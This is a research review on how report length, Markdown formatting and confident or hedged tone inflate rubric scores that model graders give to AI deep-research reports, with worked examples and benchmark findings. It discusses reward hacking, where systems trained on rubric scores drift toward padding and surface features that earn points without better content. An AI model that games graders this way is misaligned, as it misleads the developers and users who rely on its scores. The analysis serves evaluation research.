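# How length, formatting and confident tone affect rubric scores for long reports

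## How a rubric score is made and what would count as inflating it

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a point value, that a grader uses to mark a piece of writing. AI researchers now use rubrics to grade reports from "deep research" systems, which are programs built on language models that search the web and write up what they find with citations, often over many pages. These reports have no single correct version to compare them with, so a rubric splits the question of whether a report is good into smaller yes-or-no questions.

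Developers use the scores to compare systems and, increasingly, to train them. The scores are unreliable for both purposes if a report can gain points without getting better. Length, formatting and confident tone are the obvious features to check, since a system can write more paragraphs, add headings or remove every "may" without any more information about its subject.

An early form of the method comes from research on search engines. For a question-answering track at the 2003 Text Retrieval Conference, assessors listed "nuggets", facts whose presence in an answer they could judge yes or no, and then marked which nuggets each answer contained (*The Great Nugget Recall*, 2025). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such yes-or-no items atomic. It distinguishes them from analytic rubrics, which score a few broad dimensions separately, and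 from holistic rubrics, which give one overall mark.

### From verdicts to a score

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, published a set of 101 research tasks, each with 20 to 43 criteria written by people. The weights run from −5 to +5. A positive weight goes to something the report ought to do, a negative one to a fault such as a factual error, a digression or verbosity. The grader's verdict is 1 if the criterion holds for the report and 0 if it does not, and

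score = (sum of weight × verdict over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The divisor includes only the positive weights because avoiding a fault adds nothing to the sum. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains that a perfect report therefore scores 1, and a report with enough faults scores below zero.

Suppose a town council wants a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. A short rubric, with a grader's verdicts on one imagined report, might look like this:

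| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the price of an electric and a diesel bus | +5 | yes | +5 |
| Gives the range of an electric bus in winter | +4 | yes | +4 |
| Names two similar towns that made the change | +3 | no | 0 |
| States that forecasts of battery life are uncertain | +2 | yes | +2 |
| Sets out the options in a table | +1 | yes | +1 |
| Contains a false claim about costs | −4 | yes | −4 |
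| Spends a section on something the council did not ask about | −2 | no | 0 |

The positive weights add up to 15. The report earns 12 points and loses 4, so it scores 8/15, or 53%.

Small changes to the rule can affect scores considerably. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses the same divisor but raises any negative result to zero, so further faults don't matter once a response scores zero (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives points for every fault avoided and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. Under that rule, the bus report gets 14 out of 21 points, or 67%, and a blank page gets 6. Some rubrics have no deductions. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions described in *Autorubric* (2026),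 has 931 criteria with weights from 1 to 3, so errors and digressions never lower the sum.

Sharma and colleagues also let the grader answer "partly", which counts as half. In their example, a report on social media earns 5 points for its coverage but partly commits a 4-point fault, sweeping statements without citations, so it loses 2 points and ends on 3. Under strict yes-or-no grading, "partly" becomes "no" and the report keeps all 5 points. But strict grading lowers the score of a report that partly meets a requirement, because it gets no credit instead of half.

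### Presence and absence criteria

A report meets a presence criterion by containing something, such as a named fact, a caveat or a table. It meets an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim or irrelevant material. If adding text could turn a fail into a pass, the criterion concerns presence, whether its weight is positive or negative. For example, one HealthBench item takes away 10 points if the response "fails to direct the user to call emergency", and a response can avoid that deduction by adding a sentence. Only correcting or deleting a false claim about costs would fix it, so a criterion that penalizes such a claim concerns absence.

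Presence criteria are easier to write because an expert can list the facts a good report should have but can hardly list every way it could be wrong or tedious. In one collection that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, presence criteria carry about 90% of the weight. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the usual rubric score as a measure of recall, meaning how much of the wanted content a text contains. Redundant, unnecessary or false content doesn't lower the score unless a criterion covers it.

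Recent report benchmarks differ in how much their rubrics cover factual accuracy. *LifeSearch* (2026) has about 20 pass-or-fail criteria per task, and its seven dimensions include coverage, factual accuracy and presentation. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a model scores each criterion from 0 to 10 but is instructed not to judge factual accuracy, which a separate system checks. This division is sensible as long as readers look at both results, because the quality score alone doesn't measure factual errors.

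### Who grades, and against what

Human graders applying a rubric are the usual standard, but they are not very consistent. *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade legal answers (Nagl, 2026), describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. Graders are more consistent with a grading scheme. In a later German mock exam that Nagl also reports, the spread between graders was 5.25 points in a group without a scheme and 2.94 in a group with one.

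A model grader is a language model that applies the rubric, or compares reports, in place of a person. Sharma and colleagues tested three model graders against nine human experts. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (maximum 1), was between 0.72 and 0.76 when verdicts were yes or no, and fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partly" was added as a third option. Model graders are therefore usable, but they make enough mistakes that the pattern of those mistakes matters.

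Graders can either score one report alone (pointwise grading) or compare two and choose the better one (pairwise grading). A rubric score is normally pointwise. Much of the evidence on length and tone comes from pairwise choices, often between short chat answers, so it may not apply to rubric scores for long reports. DeepResearch Bench falls between the two methods. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a model scores both the report and a reference report on the same criteria, and the published figure is relative to the reference.

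Pairwise comparison and rubric scoring can rank the same documents very differently. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge model-written legal documents, prompted to be excellent, good or intermediate. Pairwise choices had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for rubric scores. However, the better documents also tended to be longer, so some of the pairwise agreement may reflect a preference for length.

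### Why a longer report may score higher

Score inflation is a rise in score that a surface feature causes, without a matching rise in the quality the rubric's writers wanted to measure. A longer report's higher score isn't necessarily inflated, because the added length may cover more of what the reader asked for. If the council wanted to hear about similar towns and the longer report names two, it deserves the 3 points.

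Or the rubric may have a gap. The longer report includes the two towns, but it also includes four pages on the history of the tram and a wrong figure for maintenance, and no criterion deducts points for the extra pages or the error. Every verdict is correct, but the total is misleading because the council would have preferred the shorter report.

The remaining possibility is grader error, where the grader credits something that is not there. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the mistakes of two model graders and found a few recurring types. A grader gives credit when a report meets only half of a two-part requirement, such as giving the electric bus's price but not the diesel's. It fills in a claim that the report never states. It also accepts a passage that is on the right topic but lacks the required detail, such as a paragraph on batteries in cold weather with no figure for range. A longer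 report has more passages that could lead to this kind of mistake.

These causes need different remedies, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell the last two apart. To find grader error, they compared one model's verdicts with those of three stronger models using the same rubric on the same text. To find gaps in the rubric, which a better grader will not fix, they looked for disagreement between the strong models' rubric-based verdicts and the quality ratings those models gave without seeing the rubric.

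A narrower definition is common in the literature. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) add an irrelevant feature, such as wordiness or assertive phrasing, to a response without changing how well it meets the criterion the grader is told to apply. They call the evaluation "distracted" if the grader rates the two versions differently. This definition captures grader error well but leaves out the gap in the rubric, where the longer text is worse even though the grader has applied every criterion faithfully.

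The same distinctions apply to formatting. A table of bus prices helps a council member compare them quickly, so a point for it is fair. If a criterion rewards "clear headings", a report can earn the points whatever the text beneath them says, which is a gap in the rubric. A grader who sees the heading "Winter range" may also award the 4 points without checking that the section gives a range.

Hedging is harder to judge, because a hedge (wording that signals uncertainty, such as "may" or "I am not sure") can be the most accurate part of a paragraph. Forecasts of battery life are uncertain, and a report that presents one as settled is worse for it. HealthBench has an item worth 5 points for suitable hedging when a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give details. But a hedge can also be evasive. A writer who puts "may" in front of every claim tells the council little, and a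 stock disclaimer at the end can meet a criterion that only checks for the presence of caveats, even if it doesn't qualify any specific claim. Words such as "certainly" inflate a score if the grader mistakes the confident tone for evidence. The number of hedges is therefore a poor measure of quality unless someone also checks what was in doubt.

### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented, to show how far coverage alone can carry a score. Take ten presence criteria worth one point each, and a system whose every paragraph has a 5% chance of meeting any given criterion, independently of its other paragraphs. A report of *n* paragraphs misses a criterion only if all of them miss it, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. The expected score is

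10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

A report with twenty paragraphs earns about 6.4 points, and one with forty earns about 8.7. The longer report scores higher because it has more chances to earn points. Its later paragraphs are no more accurate or relevant than its earlier ones, and the grader makes no mistakes. Another twenty paragraphs would add only 0.8 points.

Suppose that one paragraph in ten contains a false claim. The shorter report then has two false claims on average and the longer one has four, but a rubric of presence criteria doesn't penalize them. The table shows the expected points under different deductions.

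| Deduction for false claims | 20 paragraphs | 40 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| 5 points, once, if there are any | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 point for each | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 2 points for each | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The second row is the least intuitive but the closest to practice, since a negative criterion normally gets a single verdict like any other. The deduction is five points, half the value of the whole rubric, yet the longer report still scores comfortably higher. The shorter report already has an 88% chance of containing at least one false claim, so doubling the length raises the expected deduction only from 4.4 points to 4.9. A one-off deduction would have to exceed 21 points on a ten-point rubric to reverse the order.

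Subtracting points for each false claim has a different effect, because the total deduction keeps growing with length while the gains from coverage tail off. With a deduction of one point per false claim, the two reports score nearly the same, and the score peaks at 32 paragraphs. With two points, the shorter report scores higher and the peak moves down to 18 paragraphs. Ryu and colleagues get a similar effect by averaging coverage with the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, using an average in which a high value of one cannot make up for a very low value of the other.

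The formula favors long reports by assuming that accuracy stays constant as length increases. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that when researchers asked a language model for 100-word biographies, about 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5% at around 500 words. Those texts are short, and the pattern may differ for reports that can draw on sources. The formula also assumes that paragraphs are independent, which is even cruder. A competent writer puts the most important points first, which would make later paragraphs worth less than the formula implies.

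If neither report meets a criterion but the grader wrongly sees it in one paragraph out of a hundred, the shorter report has an 18% chance of getting an undeserved point and the longer one has a 33% chance. Even a small, constant error rate can therefore favour longer reports when the grader has no preference for length.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest evidence is a correlation between length and score across reports that systems have already written. It is easy to obtain and concerns real reports, but all the causes above would produce it, and so would a difference between systems if the stronger ones happen to write more. Sharma and colleagues found that the link persists at the level of single criteria, and they accept that their data cannot separate fuller coverage from a bias in the grader. Yang and colleagues cannot separate the two in their legal documents either,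 and they point out that good legal work often lies in edge cases and nuance, which take space.

A controlled edit changes one surface feature of a text and holds its content as constant as possible, so that a change in score must come from the edit. This is the best test for grader error, but it depends on the edit leaving quality unchanged. Tripathi and colleagues could check that in one of their datasets because the criterion was obedience to formatting instructions, which a program can verify. Nobody has such a check for a long report. Padding (added text that brings no new relevant information) can bury the one finding that matters, and removing headings may make a document harder to use. Controlled edits also hold coverage fixed by design, so they provide little evidence about how much of long reports' advantage in a benchmark is deserved.

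In a training run, developers reward a system for its rubric score over many rounds and then look at how its writing has changed. This is the most direct way to find gaps in a rubric, since the system drifts towards whatever earns points, including things the rubric's writers never thought of. But length, accuracy and formatting tend to change together during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their analysis of the link between presence criteria and longer answers as correlational. Comparing runs that differ only in the scoring rule, as Ryu and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence that the rule caused the change in writing. Even then, the conclusion that the writing has got worse depends on judgments made without a rubric, usually by other models, which may themselves be biased about length.

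## Do longer reports score higher in published benchmarks?

Longer reports tend to score higher in some benchmarks, but in others length and score are almost uncorrelated. The published correlations range from about zero to 0.28. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relation with length accounts for, so even at 0.28 length accounts for only about 8%.

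ResearchRubrics reports the highest correlations between length and rubric score. Sharma and colleagues took one report per task from each of three commercial deep research systems and measured its length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The correlation was 0.280 for Gemini, 0.245 for ChatGPT and 0.172 for Perplexity, though the Perplexity result could be due to chance (p = 0.085).

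*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.02 between length and score across 800 reports. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the reports by length and by score, was 0.10. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) found a similar result for medical answers, with no correlation stronger than 0.08 in either direction on HealthBench. But *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models gave longer scientific papers higher scores, and that human reviewers often did not.

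The four studies graded different kinds of text in different ways:

| Study | Texts | Grader and criteria | What the correlation compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 101 reports from each of 3 systems, averaging 1,800 to 7,500 words | Model grader; 20 to 43 weighted criteria written for each task | Different tasks, one system at a time | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Han and colleagues | 800 reports: 50 tasks, 16 systems | GPT-5.2; 101 fixed items scored 1 to 10, plus expert guidance for each task | All reports together, then different systems within each task | −0.02 overall; within ±0.2 in 36 of 50 tasks |
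| Bablani and colleagues | Answers to 2,500 medical prompts, averaging 1,157 to 1,700 characters | GPT-4.1; about 11 physician-written criteria for each prompt | Different prompts, one training method at a time | At most 0.08 in either direction |
| Gao and colleagues | Papers by human authors, from a set of 240 | Various language models; one overall score from 1 to 10 | Different papers | Average score rises with length |

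### How strong is the link where it appears?

The ResearchRubrics correlations hardly change when length is measured in words instead of tokens. They change more under stricter grading, where "partly" counts as "no". Gemini's correlation falls from 0.280 to 0.210 and Perplexity's from 0.172 to 0.103, while ChatGPT's stays at about 0.24. This may be because longer reports touch on more requirements without fully meeting them, and so collect more half-credits. But the drops are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. With 101 reports per system, the 95% interval around 0.280 runs from about 0.09 to 0.45, and the one around 0.172 runs from just below zero to about 0.36. The underlying correlation could easily be the same for all three systems.

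The systems with longer reports on average also scored higher. Gemini's reports averaged 7,519 words and scored 67.7%, ChatGPT's averaged 6,270 words and scored 66.4%, and Perplexity's averaged 1,829 words and scored 56.6%. This is weak evidence about length, because there are only three systems and they differ in many other ways.

It's also unclear how much of the extra length is useful. Sharma and colleagues report 111 citations with 81% accuracy for Gemini and 31 citations with 90% accuracy for Perplexity. The longer reports therefore contain several times as many faulty citations, but only 3.5% of the benchmark's criteria concern references. About 83% concern what the user asked for, what an informed reader would expect, and how well the report synthesizes its material. A system that covers more but is somewhat less accurate does well under such a rubric. The researchers think the link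 between length and score mainly reflects dense information rather than padding, though their data cannot confirm this.

Unlike the other three studies, MMReview compares models' scores with those of human reviewers. The scores that models gave rose with the number of tokens when they read a paper as text, and with the number of pages when they read it as images. If longer papers were simply better, human reviewers' scores should have risen in the same way, but they didn't over several ranges of length. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models overvalue long papers regardless of quality.

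This may not fully carry over to rubric scores, because the models gave one overall mark and had no checklist of required content. They also judged these papers poorly. On average, the largest models' scores were about 3.5 points away from the human scores on a ten-point scale. A grader that judges quality this poorly may rely on length more than a competent one with a rubric would.

MMReview also tested DeepSeek-V3 on papers with their reference lists removed, with mixed results. The model agreed with the conference's ranking of two papers in 66% of pairs, up from 57%, but the average error in its direct scores grew slightly, from 3.26 points to 3.37. Removing a reference list also changes more than a paper's length, because the list is not padding.

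### How pooling can hide or create a link

A council deciding how long a report to ask for needs to know whether a longer report on the same question would score higher. A correlation between length and score across different questions can give the wrong answer. Suppose a grader marks three reports of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 words on a narrow question, and three of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 words on a broad question. The invented scores below, out of 100, show two possible outcomes.

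| | Narrow question | Broad question | Correlation within each question | Correlation across all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling hides a link | 60, 63, 66 | 56, 59, 62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pooling creates a link | 60, 63, 60 | 70, 73, 70 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

In the first row, every extra thousand words adds three points on both questions. But the broad question is harder and its reports are longer, so its difficulty exactly cancels the gain from length when the questions are pooled. In the second row, length makes no consistent difference on either question, but the broad question is easier, so the pooled correlation is strong even though writing more would not raise a score.

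Each ResearchRubrics correlation compares reports on 101 different tasks, so differences in task difficulty can distort it. Difficulty did vary, with Gemini's reports averaging 71.9% on tasks that needed a single step of reasoning and 66.1% on those that needed four or more. The published correlation understates the link between length and score within a task if harder tasks drew longer reports, and overstates it if easier tasks did.

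Han and colleagues checked for this by calculating a separate correlation for each of DEER's 50 tasks. It was between −0.2 and 0.2 in 36 tasks, above 0.2 in ten and below −0.2 in four. Each correlation is based on only 16 reports, so chance alone would put about 11 tasks above 0.2 even if there were no underlying link. If the underlying correlation were 0.25, similar to the ResearchRubrics figures, about 29 tasks would be above 0.2. A link of that size within DEER's tasks therefore looks unlikely, although this calculation is rough because it treats the tasks as independent when the same 16 systems wrote reports for all of them.

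Comparing reports within a task reintroduces differences between systems, because each of the 16 reports comes from a different system. DEER's systems range from chat models without web access to dedicated deep research systems, which did worse on the quality of writing and analysis. For all four model developers, the deep research system scored 0.4 to 0.8 points lower out of ten than a reasoning model without web access. If the deep research systems also wrote the longest reports, their weaker organization could have canceled out a real advantage of length. The example above also applies if its two columns represent two systems instead of two questions.

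The DEER result also covers only five of the benchmark's seven dimensions. One of the two it omits, information sufficiency, depends partly on quantity. For top marks on its three counts, a report needs at least 136 valid claims, 91 citations that support their claims and 37 supporting references. A short report can't reach those numbers, however good it is. The near-zero correlation therefore applies only to DEER's scores for report quality, and the benchmark's overall score may well favor long reports more.

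### Why the results may differ

The type of criterion is one plausible reason. Most ResearchRubrics criteria check whether something is present, so an extra section can gain points and will seldom lose any. Many DEER items assess how well the report does something, such as whether the introduction is clear and specific. DEER instructs the grader to judge the quality of what is on the page and to give a lower score if a core element is weak, so a poor extra section can lose points. Once the introduction is good, more text can't earn further points on an item about it.

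Coverage counts in DEER too, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. DEER's grader also receives a list of the content that experts expect for each task, and a report that misses expected content can't get high marks on the relevant items. One such list, for a report on a mathematical method, has twelve entries.

The HealthBench results are a bigger problem for this explanation. HealthBench uses task-specific checklists like those in ResearchRubrics, and Bablani and colleagues also compared answers to different prompts within one system at a time. If the type of rubric determined the correlation between length and score, they should have found correlations similar to those in ResearchRubrics, but theirs were close to zero.

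The two studies differ most in the length of their texts. The HealthBench answers averaged a few hundred words at most, and the longest average for any training method was only about 1.5 times the shortest. ChatGPT's reports in ResearchRubrics ran from 1,328 to 18,824 words. A narrow range of lengths makes any effect of length hard to detect. In the earlier illustration with ten criteria, going from twenty paragraphs to forty added 2.3 points, but going from twenty to twenty-two would add only about 0.35, which ordinary differences in quality would easily hide. This explanation is incomplete because the correlations are for individual answers, and the averages don't show how widely those answers varied in length.

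The systems' ability may also matter. Of the models that Bablani and colleagues tested most fully, the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, scored between 14% and 22% depending on its training. A model that lacks the medical knowledge a criterion requires will not meet it by writing more, whereas a commercial system that can search the web has more to add. The HealthBench check was also meant to test whether length explained the ranking of the researchers' training methods, which is a narrower question than whether length biases scores in general. The low correlations are reassuring on that narrower question.

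Random grading errors would also pull a correlation towards zero, but they are probably not the main reason for the DEER result, because its grader agreed fairly well with experts. The average within-task correlation between its scores and the experts' ratings was 0.81, although this comes from 15 tasks with only three reports each.

### What graders get wrong when lengths match

Another way to judge how much length matters is to examine what causes graders' mistakes. *DeepResearch RewardBench* assembled 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question and ranked the reports in each set by rubric score. People with or studying for a PhD checked the rankings. The paper tested whether language models would pick the top-ranked report in each set, then examined 52 wrong judgments by three widely used models on 20 hard cases.

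| Main cause of the wrong judgment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the reports on grounds outside the rubric | 33 | 63.5% |
| Mistook structure, length or formatting for depth | 4 | 7.7% |
| Overlooked missing or invented sources | 4 | 7.7% |
| Lacked knowledge and took a true fact for a false one | 4 | 7.7% |
| Other (the model gave no reasoning) | 7 | 13.5% |

A language model sorted every wrong judgment, not only the hard cases, and produced similar shares. It put 61.5% under departure from the rubric and 5.5% under structure and length.

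In a typical case where graders departed from the rubric, two reports addressed whether it is better to train small language models by trial and error with rewards or to have them learn from a larger model's output. A third of the rubric's weight was for explaining why learning from the larger model works better. The report that explained this scored 55.6 out of 100, and the one that didn't scored 33.3. All three graders preferred the lower-scoring report because it cited newer papers and gave concrete test results. Those are reasonable things to value, but the rubric mostly didn't measure them.

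The benchmark can't establish that length accounts for less than a tenth of grading errors, because the researchers deliberately filtered the sets so that the reports differed in length by no more than 10%. This left little opportunity for length to affect the grading. In the published example of a structure-and-length error, one report is about four times as long as the other, so the pair should not have passed the filter. The shorter report cites the official specification of the software, while the longer one has diagrams, code and a performance figure from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 chose the longer report and gave its layout and apparent detail as the reasons. A single case can't show how often this would happen without the filter, but it does suggest that length would account for a larger share of errors.

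The 63.5% share for departures from the rubric should also be read with caution, because the graders apparently made their choices without seeing the rubric. The figure shows how far a model's own standards for a good report can differ from those of the rubric's writers, but not how often a grader given the rubric would depart from it.

The categories also split up surface features, which makes their combined influence look smaller. In one case, a grader favored a report with no references because it contained precise figures, such as a "60.82% power reduction", even though the grader acknowledged that the report's citations might not be real. This was counted as a sourcing error, but the grader was swayed by the appearance of precision.

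Finally, four judgments are very few, and even if they were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. About 80% of the structure-and-length errors in the larger, automated count came from DeepSeek-V3, so the choice of grader probably matters a lot. Still, the audit establishes that making reports equally long would leave most of these errors in place. Using a grader that has the rubric and follows it would address a much larger share.

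### What correlations cannot settle

If stronger systems also write more, their longer reports would score higher even if graders ignored length. ResearchRubrics and the HealthBench study avoid this problem when they compare reports by a single system, but each of those reports answers a different question. DEER's task-level figures compare reports on the same question, but each report comes from a different system. None of these correlations compares longer and shorter reports by the same system on the same question. An experiment that prompted models for shorter and longer answers comes closer to that comparison.

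A correlation near zero is also ambiguous. Suppose each extra thousand words makes a report three points worse, because digressions and errors accumulate, but the grader adds three points for the extra length. Scores would show no relation to length, even though every long report would be overrated. DEER's result could come from a grader that ignores length or from one whose bias offsets the harm that length does.

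To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need a separate measure of quality to compare with the scores. Human judgments are the obvious candidate, and they make the MMReview result more informative than a correlation alone. But experts often disagree about a report's quality, and length may influence them too. Sharma and colleagues instead call for controlled edits of length.

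## Experiments that change length or formatting but not content

Model graders often prefer an answer in Markdown (a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text) to the same answer in plain prose. Some also prefer a longer version of an answer even when it adds no facts, while others don't. Most of these results come from graders that chose between two versions of a short answer without a rubric. A few studies gave graders a rubric or documents as long as a research report, but they didn't change length or formatting alone.

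### Longer versions of the same answer

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model graders pairs of short and long answers to the same questions. A language model answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, general facts and following instructions, then expanded each answer without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The grader saw the question and both answers, and had to choose one or declare a tie. A tie was the correct verdict because the extra words added nothing of substance.

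The bias score measures how far a grader departs from that:

bias score = (share of pairs in which the grader prefers the longer answer) − (share in which it prefers the shorter one)

The score runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. A grader that chose the longer answer in 30 of the 50 pairs, chose the shorter one in 8 and declared a tie in 12 would score 0.60 − 0.16 = +0.44. The formatting score uses the same formula, with the Markdown version in place of the longer answer.

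| Grader | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards Markdown | Chose a complete answer over a cut-off one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |

Llama and the two Gemini models favored longer answers, while GPT-4o and Claude were close to neutral. Claude's score of −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless Claude called most of the pairs ties. Even Gemini Flash's 12-pair lead for longer answers is borderline evidence of a preference. According to a summary early in the paper, all five models preferred concise answers, but this contradicts these figures, which Soumik recalculated by checking which answer in each pair was actually longer.

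The last column comes from a control in which the longer answer was better. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length. All five graders nearly always chose the complete version. This suggests that Claude and GPT-4o reward length when it adds content and otherwise mostly ignore it. The control is less informative about the other three graders, because a grader that simply preferred longer text would also choose the complete version.

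In 16 of the 50 pairs in the expansion test, however, the supposedly expanded version was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer, so the scores measure a preference for longer text better than a preference for padding. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the expansions, and other writers may pad differently.

### Markdown against plain prose

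To test formatting, Soumik presented 50 answers in both Markdown and plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. Formatting had a larger effect than length on every grader except Llama, for which the two effects were similar.

The effect depended on the topic. Claude chose Markdown in every comparison on mathematics and factual questions, but had no overall preference in creative writing. GPT-4o's score ranged from +0.40 on factual questions to −0.45 on creative writing. Each of these figures comes from only 20 comparisons, but the pattern makes sense, since a list helps a reader follow a calculation more than it helps them follow a story. Of the five topics, factual questions are the closest to a research report, and all the graders favored Markdown on them, with scores from +0.40 to +1.00.

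These scores measure how often formatting decides a comparison, not how many points it is worth. When two answers have the same content, even a slight preference is enough to decide between them, so a grader that added only a hundredth of a point for Markdown could still score +1. Such a preference has less effect in rubric grading. If a criterion is whether the council's report gives the winter range of an electric bus, a slight preference for headings should change the verdict only in a borderline case. A bias score from a pairwise test therefore can't be converted into rubric points.

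### Do readers share the preference?

A grader that prefers the Markdown version is not necessarily making a mistake if people also find that version more useful. Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the formatting pairs, and on average they chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Llama chose it 73% of the time, Claude 83%, Gemini Flash 90% and Gemini Pro 97%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human average, and Soumik concludes that the other four graders are biased.

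This evidence is weak because there were only two annotators, and one of them had designed the experiment. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, which is about what chance would produce. Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at plus or minus 13 percentage points. Allowing for that margin, the gap between the human and model figures is still clear for Claude and the Gemini models, but there is hardly any gap for Llama. The annotators also saw the formatting as rendered headings and bullets, whereas a language model receives it as characters such as asterisks and number signs.

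A larger study found that people do share the preference, at least for lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite short answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the results to tone that feature down. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original answer. Both had been through the model, so a grader was less likely to be reacting to a side effect of rewriting. For each feature, they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs.

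The reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores, preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. People chose lists about as often as the models did, so the high figure for lists does not by itself show a severe bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on examples in which the version with the exaggerated feature lost, the models overcorrected, and their disagreement with the human majority on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

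By contrast, the three chat models used as graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) departed from human preferences most on length and on vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. A grader that favors lists in short answers therefore probably agrees with most readers, but one that favors wordiness probably doesn't. Soumik's results may still mean that some graders overvalue full Markdown, with headings and bold text as well as lists, but establishing that would take many more than two annotators. Neither study shows what people prefer in a twenty-page report, where headings help readers find things and long runs of bullets can make an argument hard to follow.

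### Length or information?

A preference for longer answers could really be a preference for the information they contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They proposed that the quality a grader sees in a response has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the grader will accept the response. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measured it as conditional entropy, which is higher when the response contains more that one couldn't predict from the question alone. Longer responses usually have a higher information mass, but repeating text doesn't increase it.

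The experiments used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a grader chooses between a system's response and a reference response. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the references and acted as the grader. Responses that GPT-4 wrote without special instructions have a win rate of 50% by definition.

The researchers first varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. They prompted GPT-4 to be biased, inconsistent, illogical, offensive or verbose, where "verbose" meant long and full of broad, unrelated details. The win rate fell well below 50% with each of these prompts. It also fell when they repeated the same response three times. Prompts for relevant or logical responses raised the win rate.

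They then varied information mass by asking for either brief or detailed responses. When GPT-4 was the judge, the brief responses won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 65.8%. People who judged the same responses gave similar results, with win rates of 10.8% for the brief ones and 61.6% for the detailed ones.

In a further test, GPT-4 wrote new references in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and each response was compared with a reference from its own band. The win rate fell from 65.8% to 55.4% for detailed responses and rose from 16.0% to 28.4% for brief ones. Human votes moved in the same direction, to 56.0% for detailed responses and 29.6% for brief ones. Much of the detailed responses' advantage with both the grader and people therefore came from being compared with shorter references.

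These results explain why crude padding often fails. Even an old grader marked down repetitive or off-topic text. Soumik's expansions fluently elaborated points that were already on topic. This kind of text is harder to recognize as padding and closer to what a language model writes when asked for a longer report.

But the split is better as a description than as an explanation. Desirability is defined as the chance that the grader accepts a response, so it is already close to what a win rate measures, and the experiments show that both parts matter but not that their effects add together. The brief and detailed responses also differed in content, so they weren't controlled edits. And information mass counts any information, wanted or not, so four pages on the history of the tram would add a great deal of it to the council's bus report. A rubric of presence criteria gives points only for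 information that someone has asked for.

### Lists, bold text and single bullets

Markdown combines several features, so Soumik's test can't show which of them graders respond to. An older study, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also found that adding biased examples amounting to less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference of this kind.

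Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, tested a minimal formatting change on three newer models. Each model saw the same answer twice, once in plain text and once with a single bullet in front of it, and had to choose which was more faithful to a source text. A lone bullet doesn't organize anything, so the models had no good reason to prefer either version. The table shows how often each model chose the version with the bullet.

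| Grader | English answers, 1–2 words | Turkish answers, 1–2 words | Turkish answers, 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

DeepSeek preferred plain text in very short answers but formatted text in paragraphs, and GLM's preference weakened as the text got longer. Even the direction of an effect found in short answers may therefore not carry over to reports.

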